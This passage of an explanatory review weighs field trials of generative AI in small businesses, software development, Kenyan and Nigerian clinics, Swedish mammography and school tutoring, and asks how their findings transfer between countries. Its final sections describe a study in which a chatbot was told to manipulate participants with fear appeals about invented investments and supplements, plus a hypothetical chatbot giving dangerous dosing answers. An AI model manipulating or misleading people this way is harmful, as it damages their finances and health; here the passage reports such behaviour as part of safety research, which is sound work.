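Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI on much less structured work. Between May and November 2023 they recruited 640 Kenyan owners of small businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés, surveyed them three times, and then randomly divided them into two groups. One group got a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, and the other got a written guide to running a small business.

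The researchers combined revenue and profit into one score, followed it for about two months, and found no detectable average effect. Their main estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, and the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. At the conversion rate implied by the study's other results, that range is roughly a 5 percent loss to a 13 percent gain in revenue or profit. The trial therefore does not rule out a worthwhile average gain from the adviser.

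The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had been performing above the median with those below it. The effect was 0.27 standard deviations higher for high performers than for low performers. High performers gained about 15 percent and low performers lost about 8 percent. The loss is better established than the gain, because the uncertainty range for high performers just includes zero. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10 percent and says only that high performers "may have benefited".

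The quality of the owners' questions does not explain the gap. About 88 percent of low performers and 84 percent of high performers used the adviser, and both groups asked about similar subjects. When the researchers trained a model to predict from the messages which group an owner belonged to, it did no better than chance. Both groups also received similar advice, with roughly two dozen suggestions per owner.

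The owners differed in which suggestions they followed. Without the adviser, 39 percent of low performers mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and the adviser raised this by 12 percentage points. Both cost money, and if they don't bring in more customers, profits fall. High performers more often described changes that suited their own business. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another started renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café.

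Otis and colleagues conclude that high performers were better at judging which advice to follow. That is plausible, but they inferred it from what owners wrote in surveys and did not measure judgement directly. High performers also had more revenue and profit by definition, so they may have had the money to follow better advice. The main analysis doesn't separate these two explanations.

Low performers acted on the advice, and some paid for advertising, so they were not too poor to act. But a shortage of cash may have pushed them towards the worse options, because new equipment needs cash up front and a discount does not. The market may also have limited their choices. If a stall sells the same vegetables as ten others nearby, its owner may have few good suggestions to choose from, however good her judgement.

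### Which business owners took part

The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements, then required them to pass attention checks and complete three surveys before the trial began. The median participant was 26, had a degree and had been in business for a year. Klinger (2024), in *Worry about external validity*, argues that this procedure selects people who are younger, more motivated and better with technology than most owners. He is working on a similar adviser for shopkeepers in Peru, where the typical owner is a mother in her mid-forties with no education after secondary school. A local marketing expert told him Facebook advertisements there would reach only 3 to 5 percent of owners.

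The recruitment procedure kept nearly all participants in the study to the end, so Klinger does not call it a mistake. But the trial's results give some reason to expect a different effect among the owners the procedure left out. If those owners respond like the low performers in the sample, and fewer than about 35 percent of all owners resemble the high performers, the average effect across all owners would be negative. At 25 percent, the average would be a loss of about 2 percent.

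However, owners who don't answer advertisements may also ignore the adviser, especially without the regular reminders that participants received, and advice they never read can't harm them. Recruiting through advertisements could therefore have made the harm look larger or smaller than it would be in ordinary use. Klinger proposes offering the tool to every shop in an area through suppliers who already visit all of them.

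### Experienced software developers

Even within one occupation, software development, results differ on whether less or more experienced workers benefit more from AI. Cruces and colleagues summarise three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, in which a coding assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with larger gains for the less experienced. They also describe research by Daniotti and colleagues on more than 160,000 developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

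METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied experienced developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The 16 developers listed 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

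The 19 percent figure is imprecise because the study had only sixteen developers. With another standard way of calculating uncertainty, its range just includes zero. The reanalysis in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that the same data also support an estimate that the developers spent 24 percent more hours with AI. The estimates differ because adding up hours gives long tasks more weight than averaging the change per task does. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is more striking than either estimate, and it is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

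METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. According to METR (2026), the returning developers were 18 percent faster with AI and the new ones 4 percent faster, but both ranges include zero. METR considers these data unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and that 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing people and tasks are probably those that AI helps most, so the true gain is likely to be larger.

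The gain also varied by task. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the same data, reports a time saving of 6 percent overall and 12 percent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR's latest experiment, a pilot called *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant AI, which avoids the problem of people who won't work without it. Participants had eight hours to make a program that trains an AI model run faster. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This speedup is relative to an older model, so it can't be compared with the 19 percent slowdown.

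Faster work by individuals doesn't always mean that the firm produces more. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found in records from 718 firms that AI assistants and agents made developers write code faster, but that software output rose by less. When developers used agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. The same tools might therefore raise output more at a firm with spare reviewers than at one where a single senior developer checks everything.

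### Which explanation fits

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison shows why their results differ.

| Work | AI model | Comparator | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support for US customers, mostly from the Philippines | GPT-3, trained on company chats | Company documents and coaching | Least skilled agents |
| After-sales chats in China | Qwen, trained on company chats | Searchable library of replies | Lowest-rated agents |
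| One business case in Argentina | GPT-4.1 | Working alone | Less educated participants |
| Running a small business in Kenya | GPT-4 | Written guide | Owners already doing well |
| Developers' own software projects, early 2025 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Usual tools without AI | Nobody, on average |

**Task.** This explanation fits the table best. A support agent gets one or two suggestions about one problem and soon learns from the customer's reply whether they worked. A shopkeeper gets two dozen suggestions about her whole business, and if sales fall after she cuts her prices, she can't easily tell whether the discount or the season caused the drop.

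Suppose an AI assistant gives a shopkeeper 24 suggestions, of which 6 would raise her profits by 5 percent, 6 would lower them by 5 percent, and 12 would do nothing. If she follows two at random, she gains nothing on average. If she can recognise and avoid the harmful ones, she gains about 3 percent. Judgement matters much less when nearly every suggestion is good, so weaker workers can gain a lot just by following them. A call centre in Nairobi can therefore probably learn more from the Taobao results than from the trial in Kenya, while the reverse is probably true for a shopkeeper in Lima.

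"Low-skilled" means something different in each study: a poor record in a support job, less education, or a less profitable business. AI slowed the developers down even though their work is fairly easy to check, perhaps because they already had far more knowledge of their projects than the AI had. Whether AI can help at all may therefore depend on how much a worker already knows, while the type of task determines which workers can benefit.

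Anand and Idan found that skill at using AI predicted gains better than grades did, but their participants were 179 students at one Texas university, mostly engineers. The Kenyan owners asked similar questions, so if this skill explains their results, it must be skill at filtering answers rather than at asking questions.

**Comparator.** What people had without AI probably affects how large the gain is more than it affects who gains. Taobao's agents could already search a library of approved replies, and a chatbot dealt with some customers before they reached an agent, so the new assistant had less to improve. In Kenya, only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business, so the alternative was weak and can't explain the lack of a clear average gain there.

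Lack of money is still a serious alternative explanation to poor judgement in Kenya, but it can't explain the results for employees, who don't pay for the changes that AI suggests. To test which explanation is right in Kenya, researchers could give some low-performing owners a cash grant along with the AI adviser. If those owners then did as well as the high performers, lack of money was probably the problem. If they spent the grant on more discounts and advertising, the problem was probably poor judgement.

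A newer model does not guarantee a gain. GPT-3 helped support agents in 2020, while the much stronger GPT-4 had no clear average effect for business owners in Kenya in 2023. Within one kind of work, though, the developers' results suggest that the model version can matter a great deal. A current model might give the Kenyan owners better suggestions, but they would still have to choose among them.

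Part of that burden came from the adviser's design, because Otis and colleagues had instructed it to answer each question with three to five pieces of advice. There is some evidence that more structure helps, as novices' results varied less when Anand and Idan gave them a map of which topics to study and in what order. An adviser that asked an owner about her stock, customers and cash, and then recommended a single change, might help the people the 2023 version harmed.

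## Comparing results across clinics and schools

A call-centre agent can use a good AI suggestion at once, but a nurse may also need a blood test, a drug that is in stock and a patient who comes back next week. People therefore disagree about whether AI advice will help more or less in poorer countries.

One expectation is that gains will be larger where expertise is scarce, because a tool with some of a specialist's knowledge should add most where there is no specialist to ask. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the mostly rich OECD countries average 3.9, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The opposite expectation is that gains will be smaller there, because advice achieves little without medicines, tests, staff time or follow-up, and places that are short of doctors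 are often short of these too.

AI advice may help a rural clinic more or less than a city hospital, depending on how often the clinic has the right drugs. Suppose the advice raises the number of patients for whom staff choose the right treatment from 50 to 70 in every 100 at the clinic, and from 85 to 90 at the hospital, which always has the drugs in stock. If the clinic has the right drug half the time, 10 more of its patients get the right treatment, twice the hospital's gain. If it has the drug for only one patient in five, the gain is 4, less than the hospital's 5. So a health ministry needs to know how often its staff now choose the wrong treatment, and how often patients receive the right one when staff choose it. It also needs to know whether the advice is equally good in both places, which is doubtful because the tool has only the information staff type in.

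### The Penda Health studies in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training rather than a full medical degree, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the electronic record as the officer fills it in. It shows a green tick for no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. Officers have to acknowledge the red pop-ups, but they still make every decision.

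*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. A random half of the clinicians in each clinic had an AI decision support tool. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them Kenyan, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After an introductory month, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that about 49 percent of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 57 percent without it.

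Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8 percent of the patients treated with AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. Chance could easily explain that difference, and about 60 percent of patients didn't respond.

Physicians found treatment errors in half of all visits, yet about 96 percent of patients felt better a week later. Many illnesses that people take to a clinic get better anyway, and some mistakes, such as ignoring high blood pressure, cause harm years later. The physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error. It is therefore hard to estimate from a fall in recorded errors how many more people would recover.

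Coaching also seems to have mattered. In the introductory month, clinicians had some training but nobody pressed them to use the tool, and treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could be chance. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic and told clinicians how their handling of red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent. Penda also made the software faster during this period, so coaching may not explain the whole drop. Still, a clinic chain that only switches the software on should expect treatment errors to fall by closer to 4 percent than 13 percent.

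A randomized trial followed in the same network between April and July 2025. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, and gave a random 52 of the officers the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes written with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness.

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. But the trial's main estimate was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (uncertainty range 0.55 to 1.08), which means that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. NPR's *This AI tool promises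 a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23 percent decrease, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the 2.2 and 2.0 percent.

The unadjusted and adjusted estimates point in opposite directions because the adjusted one accounts for which clinic and clinician each patient saw. The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the AI group can look worse overall even if the tool helps in every clinic.

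| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients in the AI group were at the clinic where failures are common. The real trial's results fit this explanation, since the estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide to the tool's effect, but its range still includes no effect and slight harm.

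The trial was also too small to settle whether the tool reduces treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a drop from 2 percent to 1 percent. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. If the odds ratio of 0.77 is right, the tool prevents about 5 failures per 1,000 patients at Penda. In a clinic where 10 percent of treatments fail, the same odds ratio would prevent about 21 per 1,000. That assumes better decisions could prevent the same proportion of failures there, which is doubtful if many treatments fail because the pharmacy has run out of medicine.

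Clinicians often did not follow the advice. The six physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The physicians thought the clinician's decision about the alert was justified in 28.4 percent. Unlike in the earlier study, Penda added no incentives or enforcement to encourage use. Agweyu and colleagues regard this as a strength because it shows what happens in ordinary practice, but the trial may therefore understate what the tool could do with coaching.

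Measuring outcomes after two weeks also misses some of the benefits of good advice. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a sound that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. If she had diagnosed only a cold and sent him home, the cold would probably have cleared up, and a trial like this one would probably have counted the visit as a success.

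Penda is an unusual place to test either expectation. Korom and colleagues report that reminders built into its records had already raised adherence to guidelines from the national level of about 40 percent to over 90 percent. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the same tool might help more in clinics with lower standards, but many of those clinics couldn't run it because it reads electronic notes, which they don't have. Penda's clinics also have laboratories and pharmacies on site, so the studies cannot show how useful the advice would be without them. Transfer to richer countries is also uncertain because, as Richard Riley, another of the trial's researchers, points out, standards of care there are already high, which leaves less to improve.

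### Two judgements of the same patients in Nigeria

The Penda physicians judged care from written notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) also asked physicians who had examined the patients, and got a different answer.

The study took place at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria. Community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment, so the AI never affected anyone's care. Afterwards the physician rated both versions of the plan, without being told which was which. The researchers also tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary tract infections and anaemia.

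The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, and said that in 95 percent of cases the AI tool helped them provide better care. Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 of the patients found errors in 63 percent of the original plans, and that share fell by 16 percentage points after the AI's comments.

The physicians who had examined those 59 patients saw a fall of only 4 points, from 93 percent, which could be chance. Among all the patients whose plans they rated in random order, they found errors in 64 percent of the original plans, and the share for the revised plans was less than one point lower. Abaluck and colleagues picked the 59 patients from cases where the physicians had seen serious harm or a large change, so they are not typical. But both groups of doctors rated the same plans, so the choice of patients can't explain their disagreement.

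Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to deal with it, and the academic doctors valued this more than the physicians did. It isn't obvious which group is right. The academic doctors had more training and may have better understood the long-term risk, but the physicians had met the patients and may have known that someone who came in with stomach pain was unlikely to keep taking blood pressure pills.

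The laboratory tests depend less on opinion, and their results were not encouraging. After the AI's comments, workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests. They also ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, but only one of each was positive. Testing everyone with relevant symptoms found anaemia in 11 percent, so the AI was worse at choosing whom to test than a rule based on symptoms. Treatment for the three conditions did not measurably improve.

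The study seems to count against both expectations. Most of the original plans contained errors, so expertise was scarce and AI had plenty of room to help. A lack of medicines can't explain the result either, because nobody carried out the plans. The problem was in the advice and in how the workers used it. The AI suggested 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53 percent would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35 percent would have taken it further away. The workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58 percent of those brought the plan closer to the physician's, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones. The Kenyan business owners had similar difficulty choosing among suggestions.

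In one case, good advice led to a worse plan. The AI told a worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test from the plan and left the malaria drug in. The patient did have malaria, but the revised plan would have treated it without checking.

Part of the problem was the information the AI received. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about laboratory tests matched the physician's choices more often, but its suggestions about prescriptions hardly improved. A shortage of expertise can therefore make the AI's advice worse as well as more needed, because someone has to notice a symptom before a language model can take it into account.

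*Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons for caution. The study took place outside the malaria season, and the health workers were better trained than average and knew nobody would act on their plans. In a busy rural clinic in the rainy season, cutting back on malaria tests could do harm.

### Better records and better health

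Differences in how researchers measured results may explain why AI advice appears to work in Kenya and fail in Nigeria.

| Study | Who judged, and from what | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Penda, 2025 | Physicians, from notes | 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Penda, 2025 | Patients, by phone after 8 days | No clear difference |
| Penda trial, 2026 | Physicians, from notes | Better diagnoses and plans |
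| Penda trial, 2026 | Physicians, from 14-day follow-up | No clear difference |
| Nigeria, 2026 | Academic doctors, from notes | 16 points fewer plans with errors |
| Nigeria, 2026 | Physicians who examined the patients | Little or no improvement |
| Nigeria, 2026 | Laboratory tests | No significant rise in cases found |

In both countries, readers of the notes saw an improvement, but measures closer to the patient showed little or none. If Korom and colleagues had sent a physician to examine each patient, they might have found the same result as Abaluck and colleagues.

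An intermediate outcome is a step toward the goal, such as a better clinical note, and a final outcome is the goal itself, such as recovery. Researchers often measure intermediate outcomes because they change quickly and in many patients. Penda's trial needed notes from 2,000 visits to show better documentation, but almost 10,000 patients were too few to show a change in treatment failure. A finding about notes probably transfers well to other clinics with electronic records and similar staff, but it is weak evidence about health in any clinic, including the one studied.

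The gap between the two kinds of outcome has several possible causes, each with different implications for transfer. AI may improve the record without improving the care, since a clinician reminded to write down a step may have been taking it anyway. A clinic elsewhere would then get tidier files but no better care. Or the care may improve in ways that take longer than two weeks to show, and a clinic with many patients who have diabetes or high blood pressure might benefit more than Penda did. Or the care may improve but patients may not benefit because something else is missing, such as money for the drug. A hospital in a rich country that supplies what is missing could then see a larger effect than either African study found.

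Spending on drugs is easier to measure. The tool cost about 4 US cents per patient in the Penda trial, and antibiotic costs were 15 cents lower, although clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever about as often as before. The saving probably came from cheaper drugs, so it may not transfer to a clinic that already uses them. This comparison also leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

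### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for AI in medicine comes from Sweden, a country with plenty of experts. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women there. Two radiologists normally read every breast scan in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and false alarms were no more common.

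This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI helps mainly where experts are scarce. Unlike the Penda tool, the software analyzes the scan itself, so its advice doesn't depend on what a health worker noticed and typed.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan. A single reader tends to miss more cancers than two do, so the gain in detection could be larger than Sweden's 6.7 points. But the saving in work would disappear. In interim results from the Swedish trial, which the medical news service ecancer summarised in January 2026, AI cut the number of readings by 44 percent, from two per woman to about 1.1. A clinic that already uses one reading per woman would need about a tenth more under the Swedish system.

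Even among rich countries, the 80.5 percent figure depends on how often a country screens women as well as on the software. The measure counts as missed any cancer that doctors find between screenings, and more of these appear when women wait longer between scans. England, which screens every three years, would get a lower figure than Sweden with the same software and equally good radiologists.

The Swedish result is very weak evidence about places where nobody reads scans, because Gommers and colleagues tested radiologists using AI, not AI by itself. A district without a radiologist probably also lacks scanners, biopsies and cancer surgery. If screening there found 500 cancers and the hospital could treat 50, only those 50 women would benefit, and the others would learn that they had a disease nobody could treat. But if the hospital could treat all 500, the gain over no screening would be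 far larger than Sweden's gain over having two radiologists read each scan. Buying the software first would be a mistake if surgery limits the benefit.

Detecting more cancers also does not necessarily mean fewer deaths, and some of the extra cancers that AI finds might never have caused harm. Cancers that appeared between screenings, a more meaningful measure, were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but chance could explain that difference. It will take years to find out whether fewer women die.

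### AI tutors in poorer and richer countries

The school trials seem at first to support the view that AI helps most where experts are scarce. Pupils in Nigeria and Ghana gained about 0.3 standard deviations, while pupils in Tennessee gained less than 0.1. A gain of 0.3 moves a middle-ranked pupil past about one in eight of the other pupils, and a gain of 0.07 moves them past about one in 35.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that offered 15-year-olds in nine state schools in Benin City, Nigeria, the chance to practise English after school with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. About half volunteered, and the researchers chose participants from among them by lottery. Pupils shared a computer in pairs for up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Teachers gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task, but did not teach.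 On the final test, which covered English, AI and digital skills, the pupils who won places scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those who did not. On the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year, they scored 0.21 standard deviations higher.

The winners also got up to 18 hours of supervised English practice that the others did not, so the AI may account for only part of the gain. The volunteers' earlier marks were close to those of other pupils, so they weren't unusually able, though they were probably keener. Pupils with better marks and richer families gained more, so AI may not close gaps between pupils.

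*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Ghana of Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp that works on cheap phones. The trial took place in 11 schools belonging to Rising Academies, the network that built Rori. Pupils in five of the schools used it for two half-hour sessions a week during study periods, with teachers present only to solve technical problems. Their scores on a 35-question test rose by about 5 points over about seven months, compared with 2 points in the other six schools, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. The cost is about $5 per pupil.

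The Ghanaian result is less certain than it looks. Henkel and colleagues randomized schools but compared pupils as if they had randomized individual pupils, so an unusually good head teacher in one or two schools could account for part of the difference. Also, about 30 percent of the pupils who had Rori missed the final test, compared with 20 percent of the others.

The most direct evidence on removing the tool comes from Turkey. In a trial by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, nearly 1,000 secondary pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions. Knowledge at Wharton describes the three groups. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse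 on tests* gives the results:

| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with books only | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No different |

The tool that raised practice scores most had no effect on learning. Anyone who judged the chatbots by practice scores would have chosen one that did not improve learning or one that harmed it. Practice scores can mislead schools in the same way that tidy notes can mislead clinics. The same caution probably applies to adults, since clinicians who rely on AI may also lose skills.

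For a rich-country comparison, *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly assigned pupils used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coached them without giving answers. They used it during existing daily remedial maths sessions, so it added no teaching time. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and the estimate for a pupil who took part actively all year was 0.14.

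An English trial suggests that the size of these effects depends more on how researchers run a trial than on how rich the country is. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) tested an AI science tutor called Medly with 14- and 15-year-olds. For four weeks, pupils spent half an hour a week either using Medly or revising the same topic with anything else, including other websites. Medly users scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. This gain was about the same as in Nigeria and Ghana, although the English pupils had far more alternatives and spent only two hours with the tool.

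| Trial | Time with the tool | Comparator | Test | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Up to 18 hours in 6 weeks | No extra sessions | Programme topics; whole-year exam | 0.31; 0.21 |
| Ghana | 1 hour a week for about 7 months | Usual lessons and study periods | 35 basic maths questions | 0.36 |
| England | 2 hours in 4 weeks | Other revision | Five questions on the topic revised | 0.33 |
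| Tennessee | Part of daily sessions, for up to two years | Usual remedial sessions | Nationally ranked maths scores | 0.06–0.08 a year |

Short trials that test exactly what pupils practised tend to show larger effects than year-long trials with a broad test, because most of what a broad test covers has nothing to do with the tool. In the Nigerian trial, the same pupils' gain fell from 0.31 to 0.21 when the exam covered the whole year. The English figure is also less reliable because 31 percent of pupils missed the final test, more of them in the group without Medly. A head teacher in Leeds who wants better exam results should therefore expect something nearer to the Tennessee result than the English one, even though the English trial took place in her own country.

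Converting the gains into years of schooling makes them harder to apply to other countries. De Simone and colleagues equate six weeks of their programme with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, which implies that pupils in Nigeria normally gain about 0.2 standard deviations a year or less. In a country where pupils gain 0.3 a year, the same improvement would equal about one year. The Nigerian figure is large partly because ordinary schooling there achieves so little, so it should not be applied to a country with better schools. De Simone and colleagues also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year. This assumes that each extra session helps as much as the early ones did, and the two years of results from Tennessee contain no evidence of that.

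Most of these trials measured learning around the end of the programme, so they do not show how much pupils remembered months later. They are still better evidence of what pupils learned than practice scores are.

Studies differ as much in how people supervise the AI as in the tests they use. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) compared maths help from an AI tutor with help from human tutors in an online chat in a British trial. Pupils helped by the AI solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for those helped only by humans. But human tutors checked every message the AI drafted, and approved 74.4 percent of them without changes, according to Eedi's *Launched*. The difference is also uncertain because the trial had only 165 pupils in five schools.

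A school without tutors would offer a weaker alternative to the AI than the British schools did, so its gain could be larger. It would also have nobody to correct the quarter of messages that the tutors changed. Results from Rori suggest that pupils can learn without this supervision, but Rori leads them through more than 500 short prepared lessons, which leaves far less to go wrong than an open conversation. It is unclear whether Rori works as well outside the network that created it. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a planned trial that will test this in a wider range of Ghanaian schools.

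## Judging whether findings of harm transfer

The trials in clinics and schools could detect a tool that made average results worse, as the ordinary chatbot did for the Turkish pupils, but they were far too small to detect a serious harm that affects a few users in every 10,000. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 5,000, a trial with 1,000 users has less than a one-in-five chance of including even one case.

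Researchers seldom randomly assign people to real danger, because that would be unethical, so they measure harmless substitutes. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), for example, a Google DeepMind chatbot argued for food supplements and investment funds that did not exist. Outside experiments, evidence of harm comes mostly from complaints, news stories and court cases, and some countries collect far more of these than others.

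### Splitting harm into three parts

It is easier to judge whether a harm will carry over to another country after splitting it into three parts:

expected cases = people exposed × chance of a harmful answer or use × chance that it does damage

The last part depends on local protections, such as doctors, courts, regulators and crisis services. In an invented example, people in two countries ask a chatbot which medicines they can safely take together.

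| | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Share who get a dangerous answer and follow it | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| Share of those who become seriously ill | 2% | 10% |
| Cases of serious illness | 100 | 200 |
| Cases per 1,000 users | 0.1 | 1 |

The poorer country has a fifth of the users and twice the cases. Its users get dangerous answers twice as often, perhaps because of the language, but most of the difference comes from what happens after the dangerous answer. In the richer country a pharmacist usually refuses to sell the combination, or an ambulance arrives in time. If the developer made the answers equally good in both countries, the poorer one would still have 100 cases, five times as many per user as the richer one.

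Tests of AI models measure only the middle part. A safety score from a laboratory can therefore transfer perfectly while the harm does not.

Protective measures also need to be tested, because some that sound effective do very little. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, messages written by AI shifted readers' views of a policy by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling the messages as AI-written did not significantly change the size of that shift, even though nearly everyone who saw the label believed it. A country that requires such labels by law may be no safer from AI persuasion than one that doesn't.

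### Relative and absolute risk

Relative risk is the risk with the tool divided by the risk without it, and absolute risk increase is the difference between the two. If a tool multiplies a risk by 1.5, it adds 1 case per 1,000 users in a place where the baseline is 2 per 1,000, and 3 cases where the baseline is 6. The relative increase is 50 percent in both places, but a health service with 100,000 users of the tool would have to treat 100 extra patients in the first place and 300 in the second.

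People often take the risk ratio found in one country and multiply it by another country's baseline risk. This works if the tool makes an existing danger proportionally worse, but not if it creates a new one. A chatbot that invents a wrong dose for one user in 1,000 adds one case per 1,000 whatever the baseline, so the risk ratio is 1.5 where the baseline is 2 per 1,000 and about 1.2 where it is 6. The ratio also has to be smaller where the baseline is high, since multiplying a 70 percent risk by 1.5 would give more than 100 percent.

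Changing the comparison group can also change the ratio. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to three groups. Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. In one of these groups, the chatbot was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. The third group read cards that also favoured one side. The table compares the manipulative chatbot with the cards, using percentages calculated from the published counts.

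| Outcome | Cards | Manipulative chatbot | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: held an existing preference more strongly | 17% | 49% | 2.9 | 32 points |
| Health: held an existing preference more strongly | 58% | 59% | 1.0 | 1 point |
| Finance: staked bonus money on it | 52% | 62% | 1.2 | 10 points |
| Public policy: gave up bonus money for it | 12% | 15% | 1.2 | 3 points |

Applying the ratio of 2.9 from finance to health would have predicted that more than 100 percent of participants would change. The health cards, which imitated reviews from a focus group, were already persuasive, so the chatbot could add little. Participants also thought the chatbot knew less about health. For money, the ratio was about the same in finance and public policy, although the absolute increase was four times as large in finance. The increase in public policy could be due to chance, so this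 is only weak evidence that the ratio is stable.

### Unsafe and wrong answers in other languages

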